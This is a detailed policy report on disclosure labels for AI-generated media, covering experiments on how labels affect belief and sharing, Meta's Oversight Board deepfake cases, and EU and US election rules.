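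All four tests in the table predate August 2026, so they cannot show whether Article 50 has changed anything. In the first check under the new laws, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 AI companies that month, most of which had to offer a public detector under California's AI Transparency Act because they had more than a million users. Seven did not appear to have one. Among the six that did, only one detector correctly identified all the test images from its own company's tool. The tests came within days of the deadline, so some of the missing detectors may have been late.

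### Honest omissions and evasion

An AI video may be unlabelled because the person who posted it forgot to turn on the disclosure setting, assumed that the platform would add the label, or removed the label on purpose. The post looks the same in each case, and X's rule on war videos treats all three alike.

A file seldom shows whether someone deliberately evaded disclosure. Platforms and browsers routinely strip metadata, so missing metadata is no evidence of evasion, and a person who deleted it on purpose can blame the upload. A missing Sora logo looks more suspicious, but the Washington Post noted that subscribers to OpenAI's "pro" plan could download some videos without it. Developers who used Sora through OpenAI's programming interface got videos with neither the logo nor the metadata.

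Conduct over time is better evidence that a failure to label was deliberate. A creator who keeps posting unlabelled videos after two warnings can no longer claim not to know the rule. A deleted message asking for "the version without the watermark" would be stronger evidence, but only a court is likely to obtain it. Platforms can also avoid judging intent at first, as YouTube does, by adding the label themselves and penalising only repeated failures. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish its penalties for not disclosing, which would at least let honest users know what they risk.

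### Who has a reason to comply

A disclosure rule mainly binds people who were not going to deceive anyone, because those who mean to deceive have the strongest reason to leave the label off. The fake withdrawal video would lose most of its effect if it were labelled, since it works only on people who think the candidate has really quit. An advertiser loses very little by putting an AI icon on a picture of a sofa.

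The list of signatories to the EU code fits this pattern. The code had 266 signatories by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). The 219 that signed the section for deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania. None of these three was a likely source of election deepfakes, though their promises may well be useful to customers who want to know whether a picture is real.

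Because of this asymmetry, an audit could find that the share of labelled content had risen from a third to two-thirds only because more advertisers and hobbyists were complying, while the number of deceptive fakes stayed the same. A better measure would be the labelling rate among clips that fact-checkers have found to be deceptive.

Defenders of disclosure rules can reasonably reply that the rules can work even if liars don't label their fakes, because a missing label is itself an offence and is easier to prove than bad intent. The enforcer has to show that the content is synthetic, that the person had a duty to disclose it and that there was no label. The Federal Communications Commission's case against Kramer centred on a similarly provable fact, the false caller ID, though that charge also required intent.

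A consultant who arranged a similar call in the EU today would be required, as a professional, to disclose that the voice was synthetic. Intending the call as a warning about AI would be no defence, nor would the fact that the election didn't count. If the call opened without a disclaimer, the recording would provide most of the evidence needed to prove a breach.

The charge is much less useful against people who can't be identified. It also fails against private individuals in the EU, whom the Act exempts, and when nobody can establish where a file came from. It is most useful against campaigns, agencies and consultants, who can be traced by name and invoice, have reputations to protect, and might otherwise defend a deceptive clip as a joke.

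A missing label is easy to prove, which makes the charge easy to misuse. An official who dislikes a satirist could prove a missing label far more quickly than an intent to deceive voters, and might ignore the same omission by an ally. The Act's maximum fine would ruin a small studio, though authorities can take a company's size into account. Legislators can reduce the danger by keeping the penalty for a first omission small, such as an order to add the label, and reserving heavy fines for people who remove labels or refuse to add them.

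## What labels do to viewers

Disclosure rules rest on the assumption that a labelled fake does much less harm than an unlabelled one. Researchers have tested this since 2022, mostly by showing people the same post with and without a label and comparing their answers.

### Labels about method and labels about deception

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes labels that describe how content was made, such as "AI-generated", from labels that warn that it may mislead. It calls the aim of the first kind "process-based" and the aim of the second "impact-based", and later work calls the warnings harm-based. The looped video of Biden and his granddaughter was made with ordinary editing, so it could get a warning but not an "AI-generated" label. A family photo from which software has erased a stranger could get an "AI-generated" label, though it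 misleads nobody about anything important. The icon in the EU's code of practice is a process label.

Process labels, which say only that AI made a file, are easier to administer than labels that call it misleading, because metadata can often show that AI was used but cannot show that the file misleads. People who distrust fact-checkers may also accept a neutral note more readily. However, in a survey across the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China, respondents understood that "AI-generated" refers to method and "manipulated" to deception, but said that either term would make them less confident that the events shown had happened.

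The same group then tested labels on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025). Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, either with no label or with one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

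On average, labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the modest drop of 0.21 moves a typical viewer from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile of people who saw no label. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying the image was AI-generated and could mislead lowered belief by 0.34.

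The plain "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on willingness to share in either experiment, but "Manipulated" and "False" labels reduced it in the first. Sharing matters because someone who downloads a fake may repost it without the label.

### True posts with labelled pictures

Every image in those experiments was misleading, so they could not show how a label affects an accurate post. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two survey experiments in which 11,044 respondents judged political news posts. Labels made the AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended, but respondents also believed the labeled posts less and were less willing to share them, even when the claims were true.

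Suppose a newspaper has no photograph of a flooded village, so it illustrates an accurate report with a generated image and labels it as such. The label describes only the picture, but some readers will take it to mean that the flood may not have happened. That doubt is reasonable for readers who were relying on the picture, because a generated image, unlike a photograph, is not evidence of a flood. Readers who believed the report because they trust the newspaper's reporters have no such reason to doubt it.

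Readers may also overestimate how much AI did. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that an AI had written the whole piece without supervision, not that the headline was false.

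A more specific label might correct that assumption. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Li and Lu on generated news images. People responded better when the publisher explained that it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it gave a bare disclaimer, but they still trusted the publisher less than if it had used a photograph.

Other results conflict. The Debrief reports that in research published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and accurate ones less credible. *It Works When It Works* finds, in two experiments on political images, that labels changed people's views of who or what had made an image but not of whether it was true. People seem to learn a picture's origin from labels fairly reliably, but the labels' effect on what they believe about the world varies a good deal.

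### Deepfakes that people know are fake

Learning that a video is fake doesn't always remove the impression it made. In the first two of three experiments in Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Americans watched a one-minute clip in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. The table gives the average ratings from the second experiment, which had 275 participants.

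| Video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Unaltered recording of an actor | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | Not tested | Not tested |

The specific warning removed about three-fifths of the deepfake's effect, but some of the effect persisted even among people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake with a warning accepted that it was fake. Their average guilt rating was still 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The warned group as a whole also rated Carter much less suitable for public office than the control group did.

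The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a different deepfake, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. People who saw the deepfake with a warning gave an average rating of 1.04, compared with 2.00 for people who saw an unaltered recording without a warning.

The table also shows that calling the unaltered recording a deepfake lowered Carter's guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29. A politician caught on genuine video would therefore benefit if a platform mislabelled it. Clark and Lewandowsky also advise against general warnings, which made people doubt the content of both videos without helping them tell which was fake.

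A serious objection to these experiments is that John Carter is fictional. Participants may have been judging him the way filmgoers call a character guilty while knowing that an actor played the part, and Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out. Voters may find it easier to disregard a fake of a real candidate. The groups were also small, with only 34 people seeing the deepfake with the specific warning in the second experiment.

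Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used larger samples but kept the fictional set-up. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and all but a control group then watched a deepfake of a witness accusing a local politician of being the driver. Warned viewers thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than the control group did. The warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in guilt ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second, leaving aside variation due to the other factors tested.

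In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Even combined with the warning, this only roughly halved the video's effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story, and that only the accusation supplied a culprit. The warning's wording may also have contributed, since "likely to be false" leaves room for some suspicion.

### Arguments and campaign ads

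Labels do even less against a message that persuades by argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote every message. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

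The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so any reduction was probably under two points. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The small difference makes sense, because an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors. Although "expert AI model" is a more flattering description than a platform would use, a rule-maker worried about large-scale persuasion, as OpenAI is, should not expect labels to help much.

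Disclaimers on political ads affect viewers and often hurt the candidate who includes them. New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested this in 2024 with ads by fictional candidates and more than 1,000 participants. Its director, Scott Brennen, told Marketplace, in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), that "AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI." According to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, participants who saw an attack ad with a disclaimer rated the attacked candidate as more trustworthy than the one who had made it. On that evidence, a prominent disclaimer on Dan Patrick's "taxes" video might have hurt Patrick more than it hurt Vikki Goodwin.

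The effect doesn't seem to be limited to deceptive ads, where it would be a welcome deterrent. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants later added disclaimers to a range of real and fake videos, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that viewers became more sceptical even when an ad contained no AI material. Consultants have an interest in fewer disclaimers, but the result fits Altay and Gilardi's finding about headlines that people had written. If viewers react to the notice whatever the ad contains, they will penalise a campaign that discloses using AI to tidy up the sky behind a real speech, but not one that passes off a fake confession as real, unless someone catches it.

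### What happened on TikTok

Survey answers may not match what people do in a real feed. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform made disclosure of AI content mandatory. Their data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Posts with a disclosure got about 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*

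In the 2026 published version, Carney and the same co-authors also report eight experiments on the cause. Viewers felt less of a personal bond with a creator who disclosed AI use, partly because they thought the creator had put in less effort. Wariness of artificial content did not explain the drop.

This may be why Wittenberg and colleagues found no change in willingness to share, since people can share a shocking news image without feeling a bond with whoever posted it. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that researchers at Copenhagen Business School found the largest drop in engagement for emotional content, which fits that explanation. The TikTok data measure popularity, not belief, so they cannot show that disclosure stopped anyone from being fooled. They do show that creators who honestly disclose their use of AI lose a little popularity.

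### Fakes without a label

Labels also affect how viewers judge unlabelled posts. Once viewers know that a platform labels AI content, they may assume that anything without a label is real. Researchers call this the implied-truth effect, or implied authenticity when the labels concern AI.

The more fakes a platform labels, the more believable the remaining ones become. If 30 of the 100 clips in a feed are fake and none are labelled, a viewer who cannot tell them apart should give each clip a 70% chance of being real. If the platform labels 10 of the fakes, 20 of the 90 unlabelled clips are fake, and the chance for each rises to 78%. If it labels 27, the chance rises to 96%. The viewer is then right to trust the 70 real clips more, but will also put more trust in the last three fakes, which were probably made by whoever tried hardest to avoid detection.

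Labelling some AI images slightly increased viewers' trust in unlabelled images in one experiment. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, half of them AI-generated or altered, and asked whether the event in each had really happened. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.09, whether it read "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Unlabelled images gained about 0.019. The gain was 0.024 for real photographs but only 0.011, and not statistically significant, for unlabelled AI images. Much of the gain may therefore come from people rightly trusting real pictures, but the sample was too small to settle the question.

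*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, but *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this. In *That’s another doom I haven’t thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,354 people and found that labels made them more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, a result *Unspectacular Feed* summarises. For example, people would be more likely to believe a false caption on an old photograph of a real bombing.

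Whether labels do more good than harm depends on how many fakes get one. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found that platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in risky contexts. If 100 deepfakes had equal audiences, Pawelczyk and colleagues' figures would mean that the 33 labelled ones lost about 3 points of perceived authenticity in total and the other 67 gained about 1.3, so labelling would do more good than harm. If each unlabelled fake had three times as many viewers as each labelled one, the gain would be about 3.8 and labelling would do net harm.

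A platform could also mark content it has verified as real. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment on news headlines, "verified" labels removed the implied-truth effect. But a genuine video that nobody has verified, such as one from a witness with an old phone, might then look suspicious.

### Which harms a label can reduce

A label helps most when the harm depends on viewers mistaking a fake for a record of a real event, as with the fake withdrawal video. But viewers have to notice the label, and some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study missed a small banner under the image.

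For deceptive clips, a warning that the content may mislead works better than a note that it was made with AI, particularly if the aim is to stop people sharing it. But someone then has to judge whether the clip is misleading, which a plain disclosure rule doesn't require. Meta makes that judgment when it applies its High Risk AI label. A rule that only requires labels saying how content was made should cover realistic depictions of people and events but not minor edits, because unnecessary labels cast doubt on true content.

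Labels do much less to counter a memorable false impression. A candidate shown taking a bribe may lose votes even among people who know the clip is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that lawmakers should consider removing or prohibiting such videos.

Some harms do not depend on deception. If a woman's colleagues pass round a sexual deepfake of her, an "AI" label does not spare her the humiliation, and they may have known from the start that it was fake. The same is true of a clip made to degrade someone in front of people who know it is fake.

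## Likely harm on social platforms

When a label cannot make a fake harmless, a platform has to decide whether it is harmful enough to remove or hide. Meta's attempts to do this are the best documented, because the Oversight Board publishes the company's explanations alongside its own reasoning.

### From how a video was made to what it might do

Meta's old manipulated-media policy covered only AI-made video of people saying words they had not said, so it did not cover the looped clip of Biden and his granddaughter. Meta told the Oversight Board that when it wrote the policy, fake speech seemed the most misleading kind of manipulation and the easiest to detect reliably. In February 2024 the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the clip up, but it called the policy "incoherent" and urged Meta to rewrite it quickly because many elections were due that year.

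The Board objected that Meta was judging videos by how people had made them without saying what harm it wanted to prevent. Experts the Board consulted said that edits made without AI were more common at the time and not necessarily less misleading. The Board also did not accept deception as a harm in itself. It judges Meta by international human rights law, which Meta has promised to respect, and it reads that law as forbidding restrictions on speech if their only aim is to keep people from believing something false. Meta had to name a further harm, such as violence or interference with the right to vote. Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, said that protected political speech sometimes includes false claims that are "not demonstrably harmful".

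The Board acknowledged one advantage of the old approach. Moderators who only decide whether somebody has altered a file don't need to judge whether its message is true, so their politics matter less. A harm test offers less of that protection, because moderators have to predict what viewers will believe and how they will act on it.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it, partly because removals can look like a cover-up. Meta set out a label-based approach that April. It now uses three labels, and the Board has complained that the only detailed public description of them is in the Board's own decisions, such as *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*.

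| Label | What it requires | How a video gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Signs of AI in the file, or disclosure by the user | The user discloses AI use or Meta's policy team steps in, because Meta's automatic detection works only on still images |
| High Risk | A particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on an important matter, and reliable signs of digital creation or alteration | Meta's policy team applies it after human review |
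| High Risk AI | The same risk, and reliable signs that AI created or altered the content | Meta's policy team applies it after human review |

The two High Risk labels require only a prediction that many people will be deceived about something important, even if nobody is harmed. Meta sets a higher bar for removing misinformation, which must be likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm, or must interfere with voting. A fake announcement that an election has been cancelled could be removed under the voting rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a fake in which a candidate withdraws, because in 2024 it applied to false information about how voting works, not about candidates.

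### A fake strike on Haifa

On 15 June 2025, two days into a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of smoking ruins with text saying it was live from the Israeli city of Haifa. The page had 161,000 followers and called itself a news source, but the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's systems never sent it to a human reviewer. A program that detects possible misinformation queued it for outside fact-checkers that same day, but they never got to it.

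Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) defends leaving the video up by citing the threshold of imminent physical harm. On 10 March 2026 the Oversight Board agreed that the video did not meet that threshold. Missiles had fallen on Haifa around that time, so the exaggeration probably added to people's distress. But the Board saw no sign that the video would provoke Israeli civilians to attack perceived enemies or influence the government's response. A fake notice that the city's bomb shelters had closed would be a much stronger case for removal, because people might act on it within minutes.

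The Board was more troubled by how Meta had reached the same answer. Meta had concluded that the video was allowed because no Trusted Partner, one of the outside organisations that warn Meta about dangerous content, had flagged it. It had not analysed the danger itself. Many of those partners were telling the Board that Meta had become less responsive to them. If no partner flags a post, the post may therefore be harmless, or the partners may have given up reporting.

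The Board overruled Meta on labeling and found that the post needed a High Risk AI label. Its reasons were that a page posing as a news outlet had presented the video as live war footage while civilians were looking for reliable information, and that similar copies were spreading across several platforms. When the Board searched Meta's platforms weeks after the video first appeared, it found several versions, none of them labeled.

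Some members thought that a label was not enough and wanted Meta to make posts like this one less visible. They argued that "imminent physical harm" leaves out slower damage, such as the loss of reliable information that people need to hold governments to account. That damage is real, because once fakes are everywhere, people can dismiss genuine footage as AI, an effect known as the liar's dividend. The BBC counted more than 100 million views for three deceptive AI videos of the war. But no single clip causes that distrust, so a platform that judges each post by its probable effects will tend to allow them all.

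The Board also made seven recommendations, including that Meta write a separate Community Standard, its term for a published content rule, for AI-generated material. The existing rules on labels and disclosure are part of the misinformation standard, although many people who use AI are not trying to mislead anyone. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, calls Meta's reply of 8 May 2026 a "missed opportunity for structural clarity" because Meta refused to write the separate standard.

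Meta said it had already dealt with its dependence on partners. Before critical events, it works with experts to prepare a list of "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims" that its systems can act on quickly and in bulk. The list should work for lies that come up in every election, such as a false voting date, but as Mansour objects, it is less useful for a claim nobody anticipated. Meta also said it had partly carried out three recommendations and was still assessing two others, which call for applying High Risk labels more often and publishing the penalties for failing to disclose AI. Some earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

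The delay over High Risk labels probably matters more than the refusal to write a separate standard. A separate standard would make the rules easier to find, but the Haifa video would still have gone unlabeled.

### "Intended for comedic effect"

In its next two cases about politicians, Meta predicted a video's effect from the supposed intention behind it. The first concerned Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026) describes an eight-second clip, posted on 4 November 2025, in which Magyar seemed to rage about robocalls. It had more than 100,000 views, and 209 users reported it. Meta reviewed one of those reports automatically and left the clip up.

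Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) says that the clip "seems intended for comedic effect" and was therefore unlikely to create a high risk of deceiving the public. Meta also told the Board that the clip had appeared well before the April 2026 election.

Viewers can believe a video that was meant as a joke. The creator's intention is a reasonable guide to what they believe only if the joke is visible in the clip, because then viewers can see it too. In Magyar's case it was partly visible. According to EFCSN (2026), the network of European fact-checking organisations, the gestures were exaggerated and the voice did not sound like Magyar's. Meta could have relied on these features without mentioning anyone's intention. Over 1,400 of the more than 3,000 reactions were laughing ones, but they do not prove that viewers recognised the joke, because people who believed the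 video could also have laughed at Magyar.

Someone can want both to be funny and to cost a politician votes, and the same post can do both. EFCSN notes that ridicule is one of the most effective ways to campaign. The clip alluded to a leak of personal data from the app of Magyar's party, one of the main news stories that month. István Szakács, who posted it, was associated with Megafon, a network of influencers who promote the rival Fidesz party.

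EFCSN argues that satirical intent should not exempt a clip from labelling if viewers could reasonably take it for a real event. It adds that a label "doesn't defuse the joke". That is probably true of an actor-like Magyar waving his arms, but less true of deadpan satire. TikTok creators who disclosed AI use also lost a little engagement.

The Board never ruled on Meta's argument. It announced the case on 23 April, eleven days after Magyar's party won 138 of the 199 seats in parliament. A panel had begun its discussions when the user deleted the post, which left the Board with nothing to review, and the Board closed the case in May. Whatever the reason for the deletion, the user lost little by it, since the clip had already reached its audience. Meta kept its reasoning, with no precedent against it.

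### The Scottish councillor

Meta used the same phrase about a video in which the joke was much harder to see. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an AI-generated clip in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women, because white people did that too. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*, the same album included an apparently genuine photograph that named her and several other women at a protest against the far right, and a video of a protester with what seemed to be AI-generated audio. The caption accused the councillor of tax evasion without evidence. She and another user reported the post and then appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed it.

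When the Board took the case, Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) again cited the video's apparent comic intent. Meta told the Board that there had been no election or crisis and that few people had engaged with the post. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026) reports that Meta saw the clip as satire that inverted the councillor's public position.

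Viewers only get this kind of joke if they know the politician's position. Most British voters could probably tell if a prime minister said the opposite of what they had always said. Far fewer know what a local councillor thinks about refugees, and to everyone else the clip looks like a politician saying something appalling. The Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, a Ukrainian campaign group, similarly argued in a comment on the Oversight Board's *Portail de commentaires publics* (2026) that people should not be able to call a realistic clip satire after the fact. It said Meta should ask whether a reasonable viewer could believe the person had said the words. Minnesota defines a deepfake by much the same test.

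In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), decided on 17 September, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video under the company's rule against hateful conduct. Most members found that the clip accused refugees, as a group, of sexual crimes, whereas Meta had read it as a statement about some refugees. A minority thought it targeted the politician's supposed views, and that political speech should be harder to remove.

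The order therefore had little to do with the video being fake. The same words in a typed post would have raised the same question. If the clip had shown the councillor confessing to the tax evasion alleged in the caption, then under the majority's reasoning it would have stayed online with a label, although it might have damaged her as much. She had complained that the invented words went against everything she stood for, but they were removed under a rule that protects refugees. Meta's rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" did not help her either, because it protects private individuals, not politicians.

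Members also considered what should have happened if the clip had not been hateful. The majority would have kept it up with a High Risk AI label. One minority thought that label too severe and preferred AI Info. Another would have removed the clip as misinformation, because the harms were grave and Meta applies few AI labels in practice. Members reached these different conclusions from the same clip and viewing figures, after months of deliberation. The standard will give even less guidance to moderators, who have only seconds to decide.

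On the same day, the Board ordered Meta to take down an altered interview with a young woman who campaigns on women's health. The fake showed her exercising and giving health advice while eating junk food. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the company had kept it up because its rule on manipulated imagery of private people did not cover fabricated conduct. The Board had criticised Meta for neglecting faked conduct in the Biden case two and a half years earlier. (Sexualised impersonation raises a further question of consent, and the Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* asks for stronger protection there as well.)

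The Board now wants Meta to go further than labels. *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (Kitson, 2026) reports nine recommendations in the councillor's case, including using High Risk labels more widely, ranking posts that carry them lower in the feed, and imposing tougher penalties on accounts that repeatedly share misleading AI content. The Board also proposed a warning screen that users would have to click through. In 2024 it had said that labels could be enough without such screens, and it had worried about Meta demoting posts without telling their authors. A visible label on a demoted post at least gives its author some indication of what happened.

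Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that by September the Board was calling Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". Meta had 60 days to respond to the Board's recommendations.

### Evidence that a fake will do harm

A fake usually has to be realistic to deceive, but moderators looking for flaws will notice more than viewers do. The white birds in the Haifa video flew unconvincingly, and several commenters recognised it as AI-generated. In the councillor's clip, her voice was slightly out of sync with her lips. The Board still found that both clips could mislead. EFCSN's explanation is that most people spend only a moment on each post.

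The material around a clip is often more informative than the clip itself. A film student could have posted the Haifa ruins as a showreel without misleading anyone, but the words "Live now" and a page that looked like a news outlet turned the same pictures into a false report. Captions are a weak safeguard, though. EFCSN found that many Hungarian creators disclosed their use of AI only at the end of a long caption, where readers had to click "see more".

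Whether the event happened also matters. During the same war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged the video probably AI-generated, but the prison had been attacked, so viewers were not misled about that. The danger is that people who learn such a video is fake will then doubt the real event.

Timing predicts only some harms well. A fake announcement on the eve of a vote is dangerous because nobody has time to correct it, and the Haifa video mattered more during the war than it would have a month later. But voters form opinions of politicians all year round, and a councillor's reputation can suffer at any time. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority in the councillor's case called Meta's arguments about timing and reach "unconvincing".

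The same number of views can also matter more for some victims than for others. The councillor's album had a little over 5,000 views, which would be very few for a national politician but a lot for her if many of the viewers lived in her ward. She belonged to a group of counter-protesters who had reported threats and harassment, so even a small audience could have included someone dangerous.

### Why review comes after the spread

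Meta uses a post's reach to judge how harmful it is and to decide whether to review it. Its ranking system sends popular posts to fact-checkers first. The Biden clip was kept out of the queue because it had only 30 views, which the Oversight Board thought reasonable given how few fact-checkers there are. But this means a fake usually has to become popular before anyone examines it.

Being in the queue for fact-checking does not guarantee a review either. In 2025, after former president Rodrigo Duterte's extradition to the International Criminal Court, a Facebook user posted footage of an unrelated protest in Serbia, altered to look like a demonstration in support of Duterte. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports that about 100,000 people saw the video and that fact-checkers never reviewed it because too many other posts were waiting.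 They had already marked some similar videos as false. The Oversight Board agreed that the video could stay up, but its *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* says that Meta should have labelled it.

Only Meta's policy team can apply a High Risk label, so somebody has to refer the post to it. For the Haifa video, this happened only after the Board had chosen the case, about five months after the video appeared. The team then decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

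Meta's reasons for not labelling three fakes leave very few cases in which a label would be justified. The Haifa label would have come too late, the Magyar clip appeared too early, five months before an election, and the councillor's clip had too few views. For Meta to label a fake, it would apparently have to become popular near a critical event and reach the right team before the event was over.

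Meta could act provisionally while it waits for a decision. Some of its systems outside the United States already lower a post's visibility when they send it for fact-checking, and Engadget reports that this happened to the Duterte video. An innocent user is harmed little if a fact-checker clears the post within hours. But if no fact-checker ever reviews it, the post stays demoted.

Platforms can act faster by reusing earlier decisions than by making new ones. Agence France-Presse had already rated a nearly identical Haifa video as false, but Meta extends such ratings only to identical or almost identical posts, and the added text may have prevented a match. Looser matching would catch more fakes, but also more posts that share a fake to expose it.

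Meta announced in January 2025 that it was replacing fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, the system that X uses. Notes take time to appear, and organised groups can interfere with them. According to The Decoder, the Board has warned that AI will make it easier to run networks of accounts to do this. The article also cites research on X which found that bad-faith raters could suppress a helpful note if they made up 5% to 20% of all raters.

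### Judging the account

The Haifa page and its video eventually came down because of the administrators' conduct, not the video's likely effect. The Oversight Board had noticed signs of deception around the page and asked Meta who was running it. Meta investigated and permanently disabled three administrators' accounts, which also took down the page. One administrator had misrepresented their identity, Meta had already disabled another account belonging to the second, and the third had used deceptive means to inflate engagement.

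Rules on account behaviour are easier to enforce than a harm test because the platform's own records hold most of the evidence. Meta can see which accounts share an owner and how a page gathers its followers. It does not have to prove that AI made a video, judge its humour or predict what people in Haifa will do. A single finding also covers everything the account has posted. A banned operator can start again, but rebuilding an audience of 161,000 takes longer than generating another video.

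Intent still matters under these rules. The identity rule prohibits misrepresentation "to mislead or deceive others", among other aims, but Meta can infer that intent from how somebody has run an account over months.

Behaviour rules can lead to a harsher outcome than any content rule would allow. The Board had found that removing the Haifa video would be disproportionate and that a label was enough. Under the behaviour rules, Meta removed the video and the rest of the page without having to weigh the harm any of it did. An Iranian dissident who uses a false name to avoid arrest could also break an identity rule, and would have much more to lose than a fake news outlet. Meta would need to consider why somebody is hiding before it closed the account, which brings back some of the difficulty that behaviour rules are supposed to avoid.

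These rules do not cover people who deceive under their own names. Szakács is a public figure, and EFCSN complains that nobody outside Megafon knows who pays for its influencers' posts. Asked in 2023 how he made money from social media, Szakács said it was "a secret". Meta does not allow candidates or parties to use paid influencer content, but EFCSN concedes that this is hard to enforce because the payments are often private.

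Evidence also helps only if someone reviews it. Meta had activated its crisis measures before the Haifa video appeared, and its misinformation program had flagged the post, but Meta did not investigate the page until the Board asked.

In a public comment to the Oversight Board on the councillor's case, Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism argued that Meta should act earlier, by checking creators properly when it approves them for payment and cutting off those who break its rules. Otherwise, McIntyre argued, new pages will replace every one Meta takes down. McIntyre had spent eight months investigating AI-generated posts aimed at British Facebook users, many of them by creators in South Asia with no interest in British politics. One creator, who ran a page called Britain Today from Pakistan, claimed to earn $1,500 a month from it, a figure McIntyre could not verify. Meta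 removed many of the posts that McIntyre's team reported, but only after they had been viewed millions of times.

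## Likely harm in election law

A user who posts a video that Meta predicts will do harm usually risks losing the post or the account, but under a law based on the same prediction, people can owe damages for what they share. California passed two such laws in September 2024. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute deceptive election media, and AB 2655 applied to the large platforms that carry it. John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled against both in August 2025, for different reasons.

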